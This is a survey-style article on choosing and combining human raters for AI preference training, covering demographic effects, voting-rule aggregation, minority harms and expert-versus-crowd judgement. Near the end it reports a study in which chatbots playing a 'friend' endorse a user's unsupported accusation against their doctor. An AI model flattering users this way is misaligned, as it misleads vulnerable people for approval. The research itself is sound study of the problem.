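| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% | 41% |

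Men and women were within two points of each other on the first three traits. These figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so differences on single questions could cancel out. For example, younger people might be more willing than older people to book the trip on impulse but less willing to confront a colleague on impulse, and both groups could still get the same score for impulsiveness. Nearly all the raters also came from two fairly similar countries.

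Taubenfeld and colleagues found a larger gap between people and AI models. On dilemmas that split people evenly, the 25 models they tested each gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. When at least eight in ten people agreed, some leading models still recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. Balancing a panel by age and nationality would not fix this on its own, because people in every group hold views that the models fail to reflect.

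### Predicting one rater

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how much a rater's background helps to predict their judgements. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 raters in the United States had labelled texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained versions of a language model to predict each person's label. One version was given only the text, while others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. The ID number contains no information about the person, but it lets the model connect a new label with others from the same rater.

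When the training data included some of a rater's other labels, demographics improved the predictions a little and the rater's ID number improved them far more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics barely improved predictions beyond what the text alone gave.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had helped with familiar raters mostly when a person's combination of characteristics was unique in the data. The model had learned to recognise these individuals but had learned little about groups. The offensiveness dataset, for example, had only one Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his description identified him. It had 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, and there was no consistent gain for common profiles like theirs.

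The experiment used only American raters and four broad characteristics. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which demographics predicted ratings better than ID numbers did, so the result may depend on the dataset and method. They note that earlier research found the strongest group effects when a text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic remarks. A general dataset contains few such texts, so an average over the whole dataset could hide a real difference.

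### How a small gap reverses a ranking

The two kinds of result are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose equal numbers of younger and older raters compare a warm reply about stopping an antidepressant with a direct one. Among the younger raters, 55% prefer the warm reply, compared with 45% of the older raters. A developer who asks only younger people will rank the warm reply first, while one who asks only older people will rank the direct reply first. Ignoring ties, the warm reply's advantage η in HUMAINE's formula is only 0.1 among younger raters and −0.1 among older raters.

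But knowing a rater's age barely helps predict their choices. Two people in the same age group agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 49.5% for two people from different groups. Age explains 1% of the variance in choices.

Now suppose that each rater has a settled taste for warm or direct replies and follows it in 80% of comparisons. The best guess about their next choice then depends on what the developer knows:

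| Known about the rater | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Age group | 55% |
| One earlier choice | 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) |

The 10-point gap should matter to a developer who has to release one model for everybody, because it determines which reply is preferred. To suit a particular user, a developer should look at that user's earlier choices instead.

A reversed ranking is weak evidence by itself that two groups differ. If both groups are evenly split and 100 people from each vote, the two samples will have opposite majorities about 42% of the time. A convincing study therefore needs large samples and should report the size of the gap as well as the change in rank.

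Votes on LMArena suggest that matching answers to each user's taste makes a considerable difference. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 115,000 votes to estimate how much users care about accuracy, length, tables and other features. They then simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers, and compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Picking by prompt alone won 54% of the time, and picking by prompt and user won 65%. Forty simulated choices per user gave 58% of the improvement that came from knowing the user's tastes. These win rates are predictions from a statistical model, and the data contain no demographics, so they can't show how much of a user's taste is associated with age or nationality.

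*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared the model rankings of 115 active users of the site with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04, or almost no relationship, using the Bradley-Terry method and 0.43 using Elo, a rating system best known from chess. One person's votes provide little data for ranking many models, and the large gap between the two methods' results for the same people suggests that some of the apparent difference in taste is noise.

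### Safety and offensive language

Group differences could matter more for harmful content, because people's experience of insults and discrimination varies. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built the DICES dataset at Google (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). In its more balanced half, 123 raters in the United States each answered 16 safety questions about the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. Because everyone judged the same material, differences between groups can't come from a different choice of topics, as they could in HUMAINE.

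The raters disagreed a great deal, and Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic characteristics influence perceptions of safety more than others. White raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did by two measures, but Latine raters did by a third. After the researchers removed unreliable raters, each ethnic group had between 13 and 25 members, so a group's average depends on only those few people, however many conversations each person judged.

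A safety specialist's label also contradicted the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases, the specialist considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe. This gap is large, but it partly reflects the specialists' different job, which includes writing the guidelines for such ratings.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small AI models on four datasets of harmful language to see which human raters the models resemble. They focused on cases where a model chose a label that no human rater had chosen. They used these cases to build a profile of each model, then compared it with the profiles of human raters. If background made no difference, about 25% of every group would fall in the quarter of raters closest to the model. With profiles from three of the datasets, the share was about 22% for men aged 18 to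 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

Lai and colleagues suspect that the text used in the models' early training under-represents African views of what is offensive. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. The group of African men had only 169 members, so chance alone could easily turn 25% into 22%. The pattern was nearly the same for every model, but each comparison used the same human raters from a single dataset. When the models' profiles also came from that dataset, the closest and most distant groups changed from model to model. The study also measures how far models are from groups of people, not how far the groups are from one another.

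### Different values or mistakes?

A vote against the direct reply about the antidepressant doesn't show whether the rater found it cold or misread it as telling the user to stop taking the tablets.

Mistakes can hide part of a difference between groups. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A, but a fifth of the raters in each group click at random. The results will be 58% and 42%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16. Mistakes can also create a difference that doesn't exist. If 80% of both groups prefer A, but a fifth of one group clicks at random, that group's figure drops to 74%. Pew found that implausible answers were especially common among volunteers who said they were Hispanic, so this is a realistic danger in online samples.

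Removing careless raters improves the data, but it can also change how groups compare. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The remaining data give a fairer picture of each group if the filter removed only careless people, but if it also removed quick readers with firm opinions, then real views were lost, and more of them from some groups than from others.

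In the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, ID numbers helped predict raters' answers. Random clicking can't be predicted, so this shows that much of the disagreement between raters is systematic. But systematic differences don't necessarily reflect different values. A rater may also be predictable because they never use the ends of a five-point scale or misunderstand the instructions in the same way every time.

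Raters' written reasons can also show whether they disliked an answer or misread it. PRISM's participants wrote an average of 29 words about what was good or bad in each conversation.

### Which topics divide people most?

People largely agree that an AI should be accurate, but disagree about whether it should share their values. Before PRISM's participants talked to any model, Kirk and colleagues asked them to score the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people's scores were close to these averages. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with scores spread widely on both sides.

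People who agree that accuracy matters can still disagree about how much of it to trade for something else. In the LMArena votes, accuracy was the feature users valued most on average, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that users vary widely in how much weight they give it. Users also differ in their taste for length and tables. Such disagreements may come up in any conversation, including one about a recipe.

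For harmful content, Lai and colleagues report how often raters agreed in the four datasets they used:

| What raters judged | Average raters per text | Texts with full agreement | Labels that differed from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 5.9 | 36% | 26% |
| Acceptability | 5.7 | 11% | 33% |
| Hate speech | 5.5 | 2% | 35% |
| Offensiveness | 32.3 | 0.5% | 47% |

Raters agreed most about violence and least about offensiveness. The table exaggerates this difference, because 32 people are much less likely to be unanimous than six. The texts and rating scales also differed, and the violence dataset may contain more plainly harmless posts. The order still makes sense, because whether a post calls for violence depends mostly on what it says, while offensiveness depends more on who is reading.

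General conversations provide little evidence about whether people disagree on safety. In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% of comparisons on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that participants had little to judge because ordinary conversations rarely raise such issues. These ties don't show that people of different ages or politics would agree about how a chatbot should respond to a racist joke or a request for advice on abortion. To find out, a developer has to show raters such cases deliberately, as PRISM and DICES did.

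## What happens to minority preferences when ratings are combined?

A developer can recruit raters who match the population perfectly and still train a model that serves a large part of that population badly. This can happen because training combines many people's choices into one reward for each answer. Developers rarely choose this aggregation rule deliberately, because it comes with the formula that turns choices into rewards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats preference training as a hidden election, with the known faults of voting rules.

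### A majority that hardly cares

In this invented example, raters compare three replies to the person who wants to stop taking an antidepressant. Reply A gives the medical advice in two sentences. Reply B is long and sympathetic and mostly asks questions. Reply C gives the advice and then asks one question. The table shows how much people value each reply on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Worth to 60% of people | Worth to the other 40% | Average |
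|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

If every rater always picks their own favourite of the two replies shown, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and C beats B by the same margin. The pooled ranking is therefore A, C, B, although C is worth by far the most on average. If a developer fits the Bradley-Terry formula to equal numbers of all three comparisons, the rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. Training then pushes the model towards A, which is worth nothing to four people in ten.

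Better sampling can't fix this because the raters already match the population. Weighting their votes changes nothing, and adding raters only makes the estimate of the 60–40 split more precise. Each person has one vote, regardless of how much they care about the outcome. Moving from A to C leaves each member of the majority 0.1 worse off and each member of the minority 0.9 better off, but the votes don't record that difference.

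Some people would defend A because most people want it and nobody can verify a claim to care nine times as much as someone else. Averaging also gives the most influence to the people who feel most strongly, which could be dangerous if those people are extremists. But a developer who prefers majority rule for these reasons should choose it knowingly.

Real raters are less consistent than the ones in this example, and that can help. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in reward replaced by the gap in value times a number β. A higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 4.6, a rater who compares a perfect answer with a worthless one picks the worthless one 1% of the time. In the example, members of the majority would then choose A over C only 61% of the time, because they value the two almost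 equally, while members of the minority would choose C 98% of the time. C would come first, beating A with 63% of the votes and B with 75%. A would lead the pooled ranking only if raters picked the better of two replies more than seven times out of eight when the replies differed in value by just 0.1.

The hesitation helps only because people hesitate most over the choices they care least about. Careless clicking doesn't help, because it pulls every result equally towards 50–50 and leaves A in first place.

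### Why reward models behave like a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when its data omits something that affects people's choices. The paper calls this missing information *hidden context*. It can be the rater's identity, as in the example, but also the instructions the rater followed or a momentary mistake by the rater.

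They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of votes that an answer wins against the alternatives. In the example with perfectly consistent raters, the Borda count is 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any reward.

A Borda count depends on which other answers are in the collection. Suppose the developer adds C2, a copy of C with one clumsy sentence, and everyone likes it slightly less than C. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. C now wins 40% against A, 60% against B and 100% against C2, an average of 67%, so it moves into first place even though nobody has changed their mind about A or C. Near-copies are common when a language model writes the candidates. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) offers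 a partial solution. If an answer's value is a weighted sum of a limited number of features, the limit on the worst-case loss can depend on the number of features instead of the number of answers, so adding duplicates doesn't worsen that limit.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the minority in the original example pretends to prefer C to B, C wins all its comparisons with B, its Borda count rises to 70%, and the minority gets a reply worth 0.9 to it instead of 0. The majority could retaliate by pretending to prefer B to C, which would put A back in front, but the data would then misrepresent both groups' preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove this incentive, mainly one in which a single randomly chosen person decides. In the example, that rule would produce A 60% of the time, B 40%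 of the time and C never, for an average value of only 0.52.

Pooling is harmless under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average values if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Small slips in judging grammar may roughly meet this condition. The example does not meet it, because opinion is sharply split on A and B and unanimous on C. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

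Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives some of information they need to afford university.

A reward model can at least show that such a conflict exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single reward with a range of possible scores, which should be wide where raters disagree for hidden reasons. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases designed to trick a chatbot. A version that scored each answer near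 the bottom of its range did so in 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These results are old and apply to reward models, not finished chatbots. Such cautious scoring also suits safety better than taste, because a reply that some people love and others dislike would also get a low score.

### How large can the loss become?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, which is the highest average value a permitted model could achieve, divided by the average value the trained model achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the example with perfectly consistent raters, the distortion is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

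Their results concern the worst case over all possible populations. They assume values between 0 and 1, the same β for everyone, a single prompt and unlimited comparisons. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. At β = 4.6 this is 2.34. An invented population shows where the limit comes from. A tenth of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everybody else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at about 0.048. With β = 4.6, every comparison comes out at 50–50, so the votes give no clue which answer is special. Its average value is 0.1, compared with 0.043 for the rest, but a developer who can only guess will almost always miss it.

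| Method, at β = 4.6 | Model free to change | Model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 at worst | 2.34 at worst |
| Reward model or direct preference optimization | Worst case between 2.34 and 5.5 | Worst case can grow exponentially with β |

*Nash learning* does not assign a reward to each answer. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. This gives it the best possible guarantee for the average, though that guarantee disappears as β rises. It gives minorities no special protection, and with perfectly consistent raters it would still choose A in the example.

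The exponential result comes from a population in which pooling favours a tiny minority. Nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the majority loves but the starting model almost never writes, so training can only shift the model between two other answers. The first gives the majority a little value, and the second is loved by a few people. Their votes help the second answer do slightly better than the first when compared with the popular one, so it gets the higher reward, and nearly everyone gets an answer that is worthless to them.

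The example depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the model normally writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original paper, examine this mismatch in a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse training with a cap on rewards and defend the standard method as "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning it serves average value reasonably well. The exponential figure is therefore best read as a warning about how developers choose comparisons, not as an estimate of the harm in existing chatbots.

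The same mathematics applies to LMArena, which ranks models with a single Bradley-Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. They are also concerned about the site showing new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking is sensitive to which models are compared with each other.

### When every answer on offer is the same kind

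No voting rule could have chosen C if the raters had seen only A and slight variations of it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta study that produced the Community Alignment dataset, tested whether ordinary preference data have this problem.

The researchers first surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). The polling company YouGov recruited participants to match each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four short answers to each. One answer was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one from each end of a scale and one in between.

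Most of the prompts used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy and diversity. For example, a traditional reply to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

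The answers people chose varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were everyday rather than political. A developer who made one model per country would therefore have missed most of the disagreement.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models of the time and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants scored within the models' range. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

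The 41% probably exaggerates the mismatch. The main analysis left out all cases where participants chose Llama's default answer, which they did 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually resembled one of the other options, which gave that side two candidates. But many people evidently liked what an ordinary model wrote. When the researchers included these choices, the results shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial share of people in each country still preferred survival values.

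Preference datasets usually offer raters up to four answers that a model wrote independently. The researchers found that, on average across models, such a set contained at least one answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably raise these rates.

Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which each answer makes others of the same kind less likely. In practice, they asked one model to write, at once, four answers "that represent diverse values". The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer rose to 53%.

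To see whether this affects training, the researchers paired the prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o chose the answer that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value better than the original model did. The figures are for the larger of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimization, and 50% means no change.

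| Value to be learned | One model, separate answers | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | One model, four answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Training on answers from one model asked for variety was thus more effective than training on answers from 21 models that responded independently. Other training methods gave similar results, except for survival values. But when the smaller model received ten examples in its prompt instead of training, it did worse with the varied answers (43%) than with PRISM's (49%).

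The experiment shows that the choice of candidates can block learning, but it does not show that the trained models would satisfy people with traditional values, because GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and graded the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two scales and that the results may not hold for other differences between people.

The Community Alignment dataset, which was collected from people using this method, contains 233,319 comparisons, against 27,172 in PRISM. Two thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English, and raters explained their choice in 44% of them. Its instructions are descriptive, since they tell raters to rely solely on their own opinion. PRISM has one rater per prompt, but at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can test different aggregation rules on the same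 question.

The raters, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour, were less representative than the survey's participants. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of raters were men. All raters had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked written reasons in English. The researchers wanted the raters to resemble each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population, and used national figures only for ethnicity, where they had no data on users. After a second round of recruitment, they could select 2,215 people who roughly matched these targets on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education. About three quarters of the American raters in this group had completed higher education.

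### Other ways to combine the answers

If people disagree and the data show it, the developer still needs a rule. In the first example, with perfectly consistent raters, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Reply | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all choices | A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average people's ratings | C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
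| Give each group its own reply | A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging ratings is the simplest change. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a model fitted to numerical values by ordinary regression recovers the average. But the average is only useful if the ratings mean the same thing for everyone, and one person may give 90 out of 100 where another who feels the same gives 60. People could also exaggerate their ratings.

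**Rater-level models** keep people's judgements separate by learning to predict what each rater would say about a new answer. A developer can then assemble a *jury* of these simulated raters, for instance six based on people who have taken antidepressants and six based on people who haven't, and combine their predicted verdicts. Separate predictions don't protect a minority by themselves. If the jury mirrors the population and votes on pairs of replies, A wins again. To protect the minority, the developer has to change who sits on the jury or how it decides, and should disclose that choice.

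Models that simulate a jury of raters have real disagreement to learn from. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and less than a quarter of these cases were pure error. How well a model can simulate a juror depends on whether it was trained on that person's ratings. In Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 experiment, demographics barely helped to predict the judgements of new people, so simulating a juror described only as "a woman in her fifties" would be close to guessing.

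The main drawback is the expense of having several people rate each answer. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that one preference example from a crowd worker costs $1.30, so using ten raters would cost $13. Records that link many opinions to one person also create a privacy risk.

**Protecting the worst-off group** means choosing the answer whose value to the least satisfied group is highest. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, sorts raters into clusters with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each cluster, and then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the rewards. This can leave everyone else much worse off. If C were worth only 0.1 to everybody, and the model had to give a single reply, the rule would still choose C, because A and B are each worth nothing to one group. The average would drop from 0.6 to 0.1. A very small cluster, or one of careless raters, could have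 the same effect.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured how badly pooled training can treat the worst-served group and tested a different remedy. The researchers used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, whom they divided into overlapping groups by age, gender, coffee expertise, parenthood and working from home. Each method learned from one simulated choice per person and had to stay fairly close to serving the four coffees at random. The researchers checked the outcome against ratings they had held back.

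With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best single mix of coffees for that group would have been worth 28% more to it than what it was served. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12. Training on everybody's pooled choices raised the average for the whole population but left some groups worse off than no training. The paper's own method, which takes account of a person's groups, gave 1.08.

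The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group. A person who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of their mixes, and each new choice that person makes updates all of those mixes. This avoids training a separate model for every combination of groups, since 20 overlapping groups could produce about a million combinations. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. In theory, the method gives every listed group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and a much better one if the group's members share a favourite.

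Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing a reply about medication. The researchers also picked the groups partly by judgement, after some exposure to the data. Their second test, with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", gave a similar result (1.07 against 1.36), but the ratings came from a language model playing invented people. The method also requires each user's groups to be known when it answers, and it does not separately protect a group that nobody listed.

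**Personalisation** goes further by adapting to the individual. A system can choose among several models or adjust one model to the user's earlier choices. Fradkin and colleagues' 2026 simulation with LMArena votes suggests the benefit is sizeable. Taking the user into account as well as the prompt raised the win rate against a single strong model by 11 points.

Personalisation can also give worse results when the service misjudges the user. In the example, the right reply is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so a service that identifies the user's group 85% of the time averages 0.85. Giving everyone C achieves 0.9 without knowing anything about them. Personalisation is better only if the service is right more than 90% of the time, which is unlikely if it relies on age or gender. A record of the user's earlier choices would help, but a new user has none, and some people won't want a chatbot to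 keep one.

Some rules also have to be the same for everyone, such as when a chatbot may override an adult's stated wishes. For these, Xu and colleagues suggest courts as a model, since they issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. A developer could likewise publish the objections to a rule and its reasons for rejecting them, so that the minority's case is on record when the rule is next reviewed.

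## When are experts better judges than crowd workers or users?

If everyone who compares two replies overlooks a dangerous sentence in one of them, no rule for combining their ratings will reveal it. This is one reason developers pay for experts. A psychiatrist, for example, knows which antidepressants cause problems when someone suddenly stops taking them. Training may also help a rater notice harm in a reply that reads pleasantly, and apply the same standard to the hundredth reply as to the first. But none of this gives experts a better claim to decide what other people should value. A psychiatrist can estimate a patient's risk of relapse if they stop a drug, but can't settle how much risk the patient should accept to be rid of the side effects.

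### When several non-experts equal an expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and fear, and for how positive or negative they were overall. Ten workers scored each headline, and the 7,000 scores cost $2 in total.

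A single worker was a poorer judge than a single expert. Across the six emotions, an expert's scores correlated with the other experts' scores at 0.58 on average, compared with 0.42 for a worker's scores. When several workers' scores were averaged, it took a mean of four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, ten still fell slightly short.

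In another task, workers read sentences containing the word "president" and said whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority answer differed from the expert label for only one of the 177 sentences, which was about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya. The expert label, "head of a company", was wrong, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

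Snow and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks that they expected non-experts to manage with short instructions. Any fluent reader can tell a head of state from a chief executive, so the workers' mistakes were mostly slips, and different people slip in different places. Averaging removes such errors but not a mistake that most raters share. If all raters lean the same way by an amount *b*, and their individual scores scatter around that with a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical error of an average of *n* raters is

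√(b² + σ²/n)

In a hypothetical example, the correct dismissiveness score for a reply is 7 out of 10. Crowd workers tend to score such replies 3 points too low, with a spread of 2 points. An expert's scores have the same spread but are correct on average.

| Who scores the reply | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 crowd worker | √(9 + 4) = 3.6 |
| 4 crowd workers | √(9 + 1) = 3.2 |
| 100 crowd workers | √(9 + 0.04) = 3.0 |
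| 1 expert | √(0 + 4) = 2.0 |

Even a hundred workers together do worse than the expert because they share a bias. Without that bias, four workers would have a typical error of 1.0, which is lower than the expert's.

A small set of expert labels can partly correct bias in crowd workers' labels. Snow and colleagues weighted each worker's votes by how well their earlier answers matched expert labels. In the simplest version, the weight is log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)). A worker who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, one who is right 60% gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. A worker who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their vote counts for the opposite answer. A fuller version raised accuracy by 4.0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 3.4% on putting events in order.

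Pooling crowd workers' labels can also work on less simple material. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, had raters mark comments that targeted a person or group in threads from banned Reddit forums. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does but compares two raters at a time. Pairs of experts reached 0.58 and pairs of crowd workers 0.36, but the majority vote of five workers also reached 0.58 when compared with the experts' final labels. The experts were the paper's own authors and labelled only 39 of the 498 threads, so this is a small test against one team's reading of its own guidelines.

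### Who recognises a dismissive reply?

Emotional support is a harder test, because untrained raters may share a mistaken idea of what good support looks like. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) covers 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which someone describes a personal problem and someone else tries to help. Each dataset has its own rating questions. The 21 questions include how far the helper encouraged the other person to say more and how far they gave unsolicited advice.

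Three experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, answered every question. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The researchers compared the experts' ratings with those of crowd workers and AI models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a four-point difference on a scale much more than a one-point difference.

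| Comparison | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.58 |
| Gemini with the experts | 0.60 |
| Crowd workers with the experts | 0.33 |

The experts agreed most about things that are easy to point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77) or an attempt to explore the person's feelings (0.76). They agreed much less about whether a reply communicated an understanding of those feelings (0.29).

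Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The workers shared this tendency to rate higher, and averaging their ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level of agreement. An hour's training didn't seem to help enough either, though only one dataset's raters had received it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that workers credited helpers for good intentions, while the experts judged what the helpers had written.

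Experts and crowd workers differed most clearly on replies that the experts judged dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the helper had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowd workers, one agreed with the experts, one called it validating, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, and one thought it showed understanding.

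The 48% includes any conversation that even one crowd worker saw that way, so it doesn't mean that crowd workers got nearly half of these conversations wrong. Some conversations had as many as 11 workers, which gives more chances for an odd answer than three experts do. The figure also comes from one dataset, and the researchers used only 50 conversations from it.

Gemini did well overall, but its agreement with the experts about dismissed emotions was only 0.17, its lowest on any question and barely above the crowd workers' 0.12. It had also received three examples with expert scores for each dataset. A developer who chose it as a judge for its 0.60 median could miss the replies most likely to hurt someone.

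Another finding against the experts comes from one of the datasets, in which the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions where a comparison was possible, crowd workers' median agreement with these people was 0.33, and the experts' was only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the workers and the recipients may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their scores similar even if the workers had no real insight. Even so, the questions were about how far a reply would make the person feel understood or cared for, and nobody can judge that better than the person. The experts' scores are more convincing as a measure of whether a reply follows their field's good practice.

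### What users like and what counsellors notice

A reply can please a user and still do harm. Suppose a user writes, "My doctor only keeps me on these tablets because it's easier than talking to me." A chatbot could soothe the user ("That sounds lonely, no wonder you're fed up"), offer another interpretation ("Could your doctor be worried about a relapse and have explained it badly?"), or endorse the accusation ("You're right, they can't be bothered with you"). The endorsement may feel the most loyal, although the message doesn't show whether the accusation is true.

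In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured these behaviours, which they call Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, in three studies. In the first, GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing than the default. The friend replies also endorsed more (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed slightly less, while the therapist replies reframed more (by 0.22) and endorsed slightly less.

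The second study checked the AI judges against two people from a university's professional counselling programme, who rated 60 of the replies without knowing which role had produced them. The counsellors agreed well on soothing (a weighted kappa of 0.80) and reframing (0.69) but only moderately on endorsement (0.40). The AI judges' agreement with the counsellors' average ratings ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. On endorsement, both AI judges agreed more with that average than the counsellors did with each other, partly because averaging removes some of each person's quirks.

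In the third study, 94 American adults recruited through Prolific each read one post with its three replies. The two counsellors had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of these (60%), even though the questionnaire asked about this behaviour directly. They rarely saw endorsement where both counsellors said there was none. They also rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

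A developer who relied on helpfulness ratings would therefore have had no reason to prefer the therapist's replies to the friend's. But with only 30 instances, the true detection rate for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. That range includes lay raters' 67% detection rate for reframing, so the study doesn't establish that endorsement is especially hard to detect. The friend and the therapist also differed by only about a third of a standard deviation on endorsement, which may be too little to affect anyone's overall opinion of a reply.

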